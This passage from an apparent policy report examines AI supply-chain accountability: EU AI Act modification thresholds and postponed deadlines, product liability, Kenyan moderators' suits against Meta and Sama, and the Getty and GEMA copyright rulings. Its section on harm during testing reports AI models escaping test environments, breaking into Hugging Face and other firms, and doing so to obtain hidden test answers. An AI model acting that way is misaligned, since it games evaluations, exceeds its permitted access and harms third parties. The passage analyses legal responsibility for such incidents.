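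Several companies can also add a lot of computation in total without any of them becoming a model provider. If three companies modify the model one after another, each using 9×10²³ operations, together they add 2.7×10²⁴, or 90% of the original computation. The four-fifths guideline had the same weakness in the hiring example.

Modifiers may not know the original figure either, since developers often keep it secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²², one-thirtieth of the threshold in the example. A company that used 10²³ operations to modify the model in the example would therefore have no model-provider duties if it knew how much training the original took, but would have them if it did not know and could not estimate it. Another company's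 legal role can thus depend on whether the original developer discloses this figure, which is an example of cross-site dependency.

A company whose modifications fall below the threshold can still have other duties. If it builds a high-risk system, it is the provider of that system, and if it supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system, it needs a written agreement. The gap is for lightly modified models in products that are not high-risk. For example, if a firm fine-tuned a model on medical vocabulary and sold it to makers of AI scribes that are not high-risk, the Act would give those makers no right to learn what the firm had changed.

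### Answering for training that another company did

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for putting duties too far downstream. Under the draft, a customer that used an AI service for a purpose its maker had not intended would become legally responsible for the underlying system. The customer would have to meet requirements about training and testing done several steps upstream, while the company that did the training would have no duties. Cobbe and colleagues expected some customers to pretend to comply, because the Act relied heavily on self-assessment and regulators would have limited capacity.

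The final text partly addresses this. Developers of general-purpose models now have duties they cannot pass on to their customers. The original provider normally has to hand over documentation and allow tests, and component suppliers have to agree in writing to help. If a model's developer permits high-risk uses, a small company that builds a high-risk product on that model is clearly better off than under the draft.

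The Act helps much less in the situation Cobbe and colleagues had in mind. A maker can forbid unintended uses in its terms, and it then owes the new provider no cooperation under Article 25. The documentation duty for general-purpose models may not help either, because it benefits companies that build a model into their own system, and an employer that uses a finished chatbot on CVs might not qualify. For most of the listed purposes, including recruitment, the provider also still certifies its own system without an outside inspector.

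Even with full documentation, the employer could not retrain the model. But an employer that ignores an explicit ban has made the decisive choice itself, and can avoid the problem by not using the chatbot. The objection is stronger where the seller's marketing encourages uses that its terms prohibit.

### The new dates

None of the high-risk rules applies to hiring software yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies and procedures for checking compliance. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for hiring software would otherwise have begun to apply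 six days later.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
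| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 is among the provisions postponed until December 2027. Until then, an employer that repurposes a chatbot to rank applicants does not become a provider under that article, and vendors do not have to sign agreements with their suppliers. Discrimination and data protection law still apply. Upstream model developers already have duties under the Act that the Commission can enforce.

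### Compensation for people who are harmed

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone, but people harmed by an AI product may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

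A component's maker can be liable along with the company that sells the finished product. Suppose a transcription company's faulty update causes a scribe to record the wrong dose, and the patient is injured. She could sue the scribe's vendor because it sells the product. She could also sue the transcription company if the vendor had authorised the use of the transcription component and the fault made the scribe defective. Each company could be liable for the whole amount. They can settle who finally pays, but a disclaimer in their contract cannot reduce what they owe the patient.

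The Directive also lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A presumption can also help her if she shows that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Lack of proof was one of the main obstacles to compensation in Hopkins and colleagues' sepsis example, and these rules would considerably reduce it.

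However, the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so someone in Derek Mobley's position could not use it, however good the evidence.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped such people bring claims based on fault, including claims about discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's law still governs claims based on fault, so the chance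 of winning a case over the same rejection by the same software could differ from country to country.

California's approach is much simpler. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. The law applies to everyone from the model developer to the hospital without sorting them into roles, so nobody has to decide who counts as a provider.

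But AB 316 gives claimants no new access to evidence, and they still have to prove their case. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault, so each company in a long supply chain can blame the next. The European rules are more complicated largely because they try to deal with this.

### Harm during a test

Both the Product Liability Directive and the high-risk rules are designed mainly for products that are on the market or in use. In July 2026, harm occurred during testing, before that stage. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models did this to get the hidden answers to the test.

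In another such case, Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

A stage map has no obvious place for a company harmed by a test. The baseline table lists buyers and product safety regulators as the parties who could demand an account at the testing site. Hugging Face was neither, and nobody had planned its part in OpenAI's test.

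The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had already applied. Only natural persons can claim under it, and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had not put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence.

### Two readings of the research exemption

Whether the AI Act covers such incidents depends mainly on two exclusions, both shown in *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

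On one reading, the July breach falls outside the Act because it happened during a test, and the exemption in Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and according to one of its recitals (introductory explanatory notes), model providers' duties begin when the model is on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argued in October that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

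The opposing reading is based on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission lists escape from human control among those risks. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, applies the duty to a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the Commission's thinking, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

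Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers another argument for coverage. Developers often use their newest models internally, for instance to write code, before releasing them. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service for its own use. If the system contains the company's own general-purpose model, the same recital treats that model as being on the market. The exemption for early testing would then no longer cover a model that staff already use for their work. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house.

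Pistillo also reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, borrowing a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation between laboratory science and research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception, but not work to improve a commercial model. Pistillo admits that the boundary is blurred, because a general discovery can end up in the next product. Tests of a developer's main commercial models are still hard to describe as purely scientific, so Article 2(8) is the exemption that matters for the July breach. Pistillo accepts that this exemption arguably protects testing before any use, internal or external.

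Another, weaker argument for coverage is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. The Act uses that phrase for planned, temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. A test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment does not fit this description, even though it had real effects.

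The two readings conflict less than they seem to. If a developer later sells the model, regulators can reasonably ask how it assessed the risks beforehand, even if the test was exempt when it took place. If the model was already on sale or in internal use, the exemption should not apply. That may well be relevant here, because The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. The exemption looks strongest for a model that the company uses only for tests and never releases.

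That outcome is hard to defend on safety grounds. The victim of a break-in suffers the same harm whatever the developer's commercial plans, and a developer might hold back a model because it is dangerous. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

### The Commission's planned investigations

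Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Hugging Face breach had become public days earlier.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

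On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. According to Stanciuc, it had opened no proceedings as of 6 December. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for violating the Act.

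These powers make the Commission a strong forum in Bovens's sense. An investigation would show whether it can act as a forum for the testing site, and the companies could ask the EU's courts to decide what the exemption covers.

None of this would compensate Hugging Face. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have said the incidents reveal gaps in the law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, summarises their concern that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiments cause harm.

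## Kenyan data workers' lawsuits and maps that include labour and materials

The EU AI Act defines no separate role for labelling firms, mines or chip factories. Some researchers draw wider maps, from ore in the ground to discarded hardware. Kenya is a good place to test whether such maps help anyone, because workers there have spent more than four years trying to bring Meta, Facebook's owner, to trial in a labour court.

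### From a smart speaker back to the mine

The best-known of these maps is *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), a large diagram and essay about the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. It was made by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Vladan Joler, an artist and researcher. A stage map of the Echo would run from recorded speech through a trained model to the user's home. Crawford and Joler added the mines, smelters, component makers, assembly plants and container ships behind the device, the people who label its training data, and the dumps and recyclers that receive it after use.

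The essay also reports that Intel needed more than four years to understand its suppliers well enough to keep Congolese tantalum, a metal used in electronics, out of its processors. Few customers have Intel's money or buying power, so the accountability horizon must be at least as close for most other companies. The diagram shows kinds of place better than it identifies who makes the decisions there, so it is of limited use to someone with a complaint.

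### Four spheres around ChatGPT

In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) try to combine this wider view with the research on software. They divide the chain into four "spheres", using OpenAI's ChatGPT as their example. Infrastructure covers minerals, chips, software and data centres. Preparation covers datasets, model design and "data work", their term for preparing data and checking a model's outputs. Deployment covers the companies that offer the model or build on it, and e-waste covers the hardware those companies throw away.

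Their evidence comes from company reports, news stories and earlier research, and is much better for some sites than for others. For instance, Nvidia's report on conflict minerals shows that it obtained tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies. American securities rules require such reports, but no similar rule requires AI developers to name the firms that label their data. Muldoon and colleagues observe that many companies treat their suppliers' names as a strategic secret. OpenAI has not disclosed exactly which software it uses, so that part of the map relies partly on standard industry practice.

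Managers evidently choose when a server becomes e-waste. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon raised their profits by almost $10 billion in 2024 by extending the working life of their servers from four or five years to six. The people who later take the servers apart have no obvious way to question the managers' choice.

The article also looks for bottlenecks where regulators or striking workers could have real leverage. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of AI chips and buys essential machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Data workers have much less leverage, because many are on short contracts and their employers have less public reputation to protect than Meta does. Muldoon and colleagues add that a map of a Chinese company would look different, with labelling done inside China.

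### What the 67 sources can show

Attard-Frost and Widder reviewed 67 sources on the ethics of AI. They started from other researchers' list of ethical issues, which included eight types of harm, and noted which actors and resources each issue involved. They then searched two academic databases and Google until they had sources to illustrate every item.

A sample chosen this way can show that a concern exists somewhere along the chain, but not how common it is or which site is worst. The review is more useful for the links it draws between concerns at different stages. For example, companies outsource labelling to improve data quality and model reliability, but this can put the workers in physically or psychologically unsafe conditions. A map that lists reliability under testing and working conditions under labelling would not show that link.

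| Map | Sites it adds to the baseline table | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Joler | Mining, smelting, component manufacture, assembly, transport, waste | One product, traced in a diagram and essay |
| Muldoon and colleagues | Mining, chips, infrastructure software, data centres, e-waste | Company reports, news and earlier research, mostly about one product |
| Attard-Frost and Widder | Energy, water, mining, waste, research funding, education, law-making | 67 sources chosen to illustrate a list of concerns |

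All three include labelling, which is already in the baseline table. The review and the four-sphere article both give the example of the Kenyan workers who labelled data for OpenAI, and both cite the same 2023 investigation by *TIME* magazine, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond what *TIME* gathered.

### Labelling is not moderation

Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, employed those workers. Accounts of the lawsuits often conflate two kinds of work that Sama did. For OpenAI, its staff labelled harmful text so that engineers could make a model less "toxic". For Facebook, they reviewed violent or hateful posts and decided whether each could stay online. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that Sama provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa.

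Labelling produces training data, and moderation produces decisions about posts. The main lawsuits against Meta concern moderation, which has no row in the baseline table because its product is a usable platform, not a model. The two kinds of work can overlap, since a company may use moderators' decisions to train an automatic filter. Both groups of workers handle disturbing material, and Sama has employed both. In May 2023 more than 150 people who worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies. Still, a victory for Facebook's moderators would not decide what OpenAI owes the people who labelled its data.

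### Pay and conditions at Sama

*TIME* found that Sama paid the workers on the OpenAI project less than $2 an hour. Most of what is known about the moderators' conditions comes from their own court claims. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias's survey of the litigation, lists allegations of irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. The first suit also alleges human trafficking and forced labour, arguing that Sama recruited disadvantaged people from Kenya and other African countries with misleading job advertisements that gave no warning of what the work involved.

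Sama called these allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Its late founder, Leila Janah, had earlier argued against paying substantially more than was usual in the region. Her argument addresses the wage but not the recruitment or the lack of psychological care. Meta has mainly replied that it did not employ the moderators.

### Who sued whom

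| Suit | Claimants | Defendants | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, for himself and others | Sama, Meta's American and Irish companies | Working conditions, union busting, trafficking |
| High Court, December 2022 | Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group | Meta | Facebook amplified hatred during the war in Tigray |
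| Labour court, March 2023 | About 185 moderators | The two Meta companies, Sama, Majorel | Unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring |
| Reported by August 2026 | 30 former moderators | Meta, Sama | Trauma and exploitation |

The March 2023 suit followed the closure of the moderation centre that Sama ran for Meta. Meta was moving the work to another contractor, Majorel, and the moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. They also say they lost their jobs because they had tried to form a union, as DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) reports. AP put their claim at $1.6 billion. Nothias gives the same figure for the compensation fund in the Ethiopian case, so one account may have confused the suits. In the newest suit, the 30 former moderators want 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta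 moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

### Why the court's power over Meta was in dispute

Meta argued that it is a foreign company that does not trade in Kenya, so it is not subject to Kenya's constitution or courts. It added that Sama, a separate company with a Kenyan subsidiary, had signed the moderators' contracts and accepted full responsibility as their employer.

Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, replied that Meta has millions of users in Kenya, earns money from them and pays the country's digital services tax. The alleged violations also took place in Nairobi, so a Kenyan court would not be judging conduct abroad. On the employment question, she cited an earlier Kenyan ruling that she interprets as holding companies liable for harm caused by outsourced work they assign and supervise.

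The labour court refused to remove Meta from either case in 2023. At one point it called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide them with medical and psychological care. Mediation under a former chief justice began that August and failed. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time". In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

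On 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed both of Meta's appeals in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024). Meta could now face trial in Kenya, as many headlines reported, but the judgment decides less than some commentary suggests. The court kept Meta in the case without finding that it employed the moderators or had done anything wrong. The judges held that whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether it employed the moderators, and whether the alleged violations happened there were questions of fact that needed evidence and a full hearing. Meta had not supported its applications with a sworn statement.

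In a separate decision, the same court set aside Ongaya's orders on working conditions because he had in effect issued final orders at a preliminary stage. The moderators could still argue their case, but they had lost those orders, which were the most practical thing they had won. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports both rulings.

As of March 2026, Nothias listed the two older labour suits and the Ethiopian case as ongoing, with no judgment on the merits. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation that Mutemi directs, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Motaung filed his suit four and a half years ago, and a company of Meta's size can withstand that delay much more easily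 than someone who has lost a job and, in many cases, a work permit.

### How the moderators' office opened a court to others

The Ethiopian case concerns Facebook content rather than labour, but it depends on where the labour was done. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in 2021 after Facebook posts attacked him and linked him to a Tigrayan political party. Meareg and his fellow claimants allege that Meta's algorithms amplified such content. Meta again objected that it was not registered in Kenya, and that its terms of service required disputes to go to American courts.

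In April 2025, the High Court held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook was operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the filing. If the claimants had filed after that, they might have lost this ground for suing in Kenya.

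A decision about where to hire moderators helped determine whether people in another country could sue over what they say the platform's algorithms did, which is a clear cross-site dependency. On a stage map, moderators and the victims of a post would appear in different rows with no line between them. A network map could show the connection, but only if it recorded the contract's country and dates.

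### A bill that makes the contractor answer

Two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, Kenya's Senate published Senate Bill 51 of 2024, which would make outsourcing companies answer for any claim their workers brought under their employment contracts. A company could not defend itself by saying that somebody else had benefited from the work. Mzalendo, a group that monitors Kenya's parliament, publishes the text as *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024).

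*Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large technology companies, concludes that workers could in future sue Sama but not Meta. The bill's wording does not go quite that far. It removes an excuse for the contractor, which is good for workers, but does not state that the client is immune. Two other provisions would help Meta, though. The bill defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, and only Sama had signed one. It also makes the contractor responsible for providing tools even if the client owns them, which weakens the argument that Meta was the true employer because moderators used its software. The current suits rest on constitutional rights as well as employment law, so the bill might not end them even if it became law.

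The bill could curb exploitation, according to *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, an article on the African technology news site TechCabal. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said in July 2026 that the changes would give remote workers legal recognition (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026). But a commercial lawyer told TechCabal that the bill's strict liability could deter outsourcing companies, and gig workers have asked for amendments to three clauses that they say favour foreign investors (Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*).

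In December 2024, President William Ruto told a Sama representative at a public meeting that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take the company to court again. But the outsourcing bill had not become law. Ruto did sign a Business Laws (Amendment) Act that month, but EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) describes a different measure, on banking, product standards and special economic zones. The outsourcing bill reached its third reading in the Senate in August 2025, and Mzalendo showed no presidential assent as of late November 2026. The Oversight Lab has challenged the bill in court for a lack of public participation.

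Other legal developments in Kenya favour workers. In 2026 a court ruled that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The Star (2025) described a separate proposal that would allow people to sue unregistered foreign companies in Kenyan courts. If Parliament passed both proposals, this one would make it easier to sue a foreign client, but the other might leave an outsourced worker with less to claim from that client.

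### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage is placing work where labour or privacy law costs a company less. It is distinct from seeking low wages, although the two usually go together. A company that moves labelling to a cheaper city under the same law saves on pay, but it also saves on liability if it moves the work to a poorer country where dismissed workers cannot realistically sue. Muldoon and colleagues say that outsourcing centres are often in poorer countries for both reasons.

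Kenya fits this description only partly. Its wages were low, but its constitution protects labour rights and its judges were willing to hear claims against a foreign client. A media investigation that SOMO cites found that Meta's moderation work had since moved to Ghana. Ruto said that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of the trouble it faced in Kenya. This is what one would expect if companies were avoiding strict enforcement, but it does not prove that motive, because clients also change contractors over price and quality. SOMO asked Meta and Sama for comment, and neither replied.

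There is better evidence that the industry bargained over the law itself. Aaron Cheruiyot, the senator who sponsored the bill, said "industry players" had insisted on the change. He called it "their ask to us as a country". Meta has denied advocating for the bill. It may not have needed to, since its contractors had their own reasons to ask for the change and the government already knew companies could move the work abroad.

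### Jobs and accountability

Supporters of outsourcing reply that it brings work to a country where many young people have none. Cheruiyot claimed that the sector employs thousands of people and could employ millions. The first figure is plausible, but he offered no study to support the second.

In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after another contract with Meta ended. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to persuade the client to keep the work there. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights organisation Equidem accused Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harms that Kenyan litigation had exposed. Both accounts can be true. A single foreign client supported more than a thousand jobs and could end them with one decision, without owing the workers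 an explanation.

The jobs argument is a good reason to want an outsourcing industry, but a much weaker one for exempting clients from the claims. A law could make contractor and client jointly liable and let them divide the cost by contract, roughly as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for the makers of components and finished products. Some work would probably still move elsewhere, since shared liability costs clients more than none and Ghana or Uganda may not impose it. The threat to move work is effective because a poor country that acts alone takes that risk on everyone's behalf.

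Kenya's courts have so far required Meta only to appear and argue its case, though defenders of outsourcing can also cite this as evidence that the courts have power over the company. If the moderators win, they will have to collect from a company whose main assets are in other countries. They would be better placed than the European regulators whom Clearview AI has largely refused to pay, because Meta earns money from Kenyan users and would have something to lose by ignoring the judgment. People who label data for a developer with no customers in Kenya would be in a weaker position than the moderators.

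Outsourcing gave Meta a serious argument that somebody else was responsible, and years of delay while courts considered it, but has not so far given Meta immunity. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "outsourcing evades accountability".

### One site in several countries

The "Data labelling" row in the baseline table lists annotators, unions, client companies and labour courts as possible forums. A row for moderation would look much the same, and it would not show that the employer was the Kenyan subsidiary of a San Francisco company, that the client was in California and Dublin, that some workers came from South Africa and elsewhere, or that the only court hearing their claims was in Nairobi.

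Adding the site still does some good. Journalists brought Meta bad publicity by tracing Sama's contract back to it, and workers cannot address a demand to a client whose name they don't know. But the Kenyan cases depended on details that none of the three maps is designed to record. Who the employer was depends partly on who signed the employment contracts, supervised the work and supplied the software. The location of each company's assets and income affects whether workers can collect on a judgment. The dates of the contract can decide whether a court has jurisdiction, and readers can use them to see when the map has gone out of date.

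Another approach is to put the duty on the client in its own country. Since 2023, Germany has required large companies to ensure that their suppliers meet minimum standards, including on forced labour and freedom of association. Such a duty would still apply if the client moved its moderation from Nairobi to Ghana. The German law now covers only companies with at least 1,000 employees, and Muldoon and colleagues point out that AI developers can be surprisingly small. OpenAI had about 1,200 employees in 2024, when ChatGPT was already one of the best-known products in the world, so an American law with the same threshold would only just have covered it.

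## Copyright rulings on training data in London and Munich

The moderators' office in Nairobi helped give a Kenyan court power over Meta. In copyright disputes about AI, the relevant location is often where the computers are, because a country's copyright law generally covers only copying within its borders. Two courts ruled on such disputes a week apart in November 2025. In London, the picture agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. In Munich, GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and composers, won most of its case against OpenAI over song lyrics.

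Both cases raise the technical question of whether a trained model contains copies of the works it can reproduce. A photographer or songwriter can pursue whoever copied their work to train the model. If the model itself contains a copy, they may also be able to pursue companies that host or distribute it, including some that had no part in the training.

### Memorisation

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A single picture or page of text normally changes them only slightly, and the model ends up with general patterns. But when the training data contains the same item many times, some of the weights can fit it so closely that the model can reproduce it.

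*The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) defines an item as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Extraction means that a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy. Regurgitation means that the model produces one, whatever the user intended. A model can therefore memorise a text without ever showing it to users, for instance because a filter blocks the output. Memorisation happens during training and its extent depends on the developer's training choices, while regurgitation also depends on the product built around the model.

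Grimmelmann concludes that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in copyright law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to choose a narrower test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. One difficulty is that models generate text partly by chance, so the same prompt may produce a song once and not the next time. Lemley and Cooper find the outcome they predict unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several lawsuits over AI training, including the Anthropic case described below, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

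### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Several organisations in different countries made Stable Diffusion. Academic researchers in Munich and Heidelberg designed the underlying model. LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, compiled 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. Stability, an English company, provided the computing power, which it rented from Amazon outside the United Kingdom. Training involved downloading the images to Amazon's storage and then copying them temporarily into the processors' memory. Stability accepted that at least some of the images came from Getty's websites.

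Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs and films, and Getty relied on 28 of them as samples. It originally claimed that the training, the model's outputs and the model itself infringed copyright, and it also brought claims over database rights and trade marks. Getty abandoned much of its case shortly before closing arguments, so Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's High Court judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, covers only some of these claims.

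Getty dropped the training claim because it had found no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom. It dropped the claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. The database claim depended on those two. In a later ruling on the final order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), Smith dismissed the abandoned claims but wanted the order to record how they had ended, so that nobody could suggest she had decided them. No English court has therefore ruled on whether it is lawful to train a model on copyright works without a licence.

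As a result, AI companies can train abroad, beyond the reach of UK copyright law, according to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026). TechnoLlama's blog post *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out the irony that British law gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, because it allows less text and data mining than some other countries' laws do, and training elsewhere then prevents British claims. This would be regulatory arbitrage of the kind alleged in Kenya, although Stability may simply have used the computers that Amazon offered.

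Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement. Under British law, a person infringes copyright by importing an "infringing copy" for business purposes, or distributing one, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Something made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The rule covers a shipment of pirated discs, for example, and Getty argued that it also covered the weights of Stable Diffusion, because training the model had involved copying Getty's pictures and British users had downloaded the weights.

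Smith agreed that an "article", the term used in the statute, can be intangible, since otherwise authors would lose protection whenever someone traded in files instead of objects. But an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In a 2004 case, a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy only for that time. Smith found that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never contained Getty's pictures, and called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

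One expert compared the full LAION dataset, which takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, with the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion, which take up 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger. The parts that developers used for training list roughly 3 billion images, which leaves about one byte of weights per image, enough for a single letter of text. The model therefore cannot have stored all of its training images, but it could have stored a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images, probably because those images appeared many times.

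Getty accepted that the model did not store its works, and it neither argued nor offered evidence that the model had memorised any of them. Getty said it did not need such evidence, because the copying during training was enough. Smith therefore ruled on weights that both sides agreed contained no copy of a Getty picture.

Getty also failed to hold Stability responsible for the first public downloads. The researchers had published those versions on their own pages at Hugging Face and GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stability had funded the computing, announced the launch and linked to the pages, but Smith considered this to be assistance, and Getty had expressly declined to argue that Stability and the researchers were jointly liable. Stability did accept responsibility for later versions. Although the public knew Stable Diffusion as Stability's product, in law the researchers had released the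 first versions. This is an example of the problem of many hands, which a stage map with one "developer" would conceal.

Getty did win a limited victory on trade marks, because some generated images carried its watermark.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) by SUISA, GEMA's Swiss counterpart. The case concerned versions 4 and 4o of the model behind ChatGPT. GEMA asked for an injunction, damages and information about OpenAI's use of the lyrics. It also claimed that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

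*Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not dispute having trained on the lyrics. The parties disagreed about whether the model had kept them. GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT recited large parts of the songs word for word in response to questions as simple as what the refrain was. The judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. They also relied on computer science research showing that training data can remain in a model's weights in retrievable form. OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified specific data inside the model that corresponded to a song. The court considered such identification unnecessary, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*.

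That seems right. Someone who opens an encrypted file with the correct password has shown that the file contains the document, even without knowing where on the disk each sentence is stored. The objection would have been stronger if the prompts had already included most of the lyrics, because the user would then have supplied much of the text.

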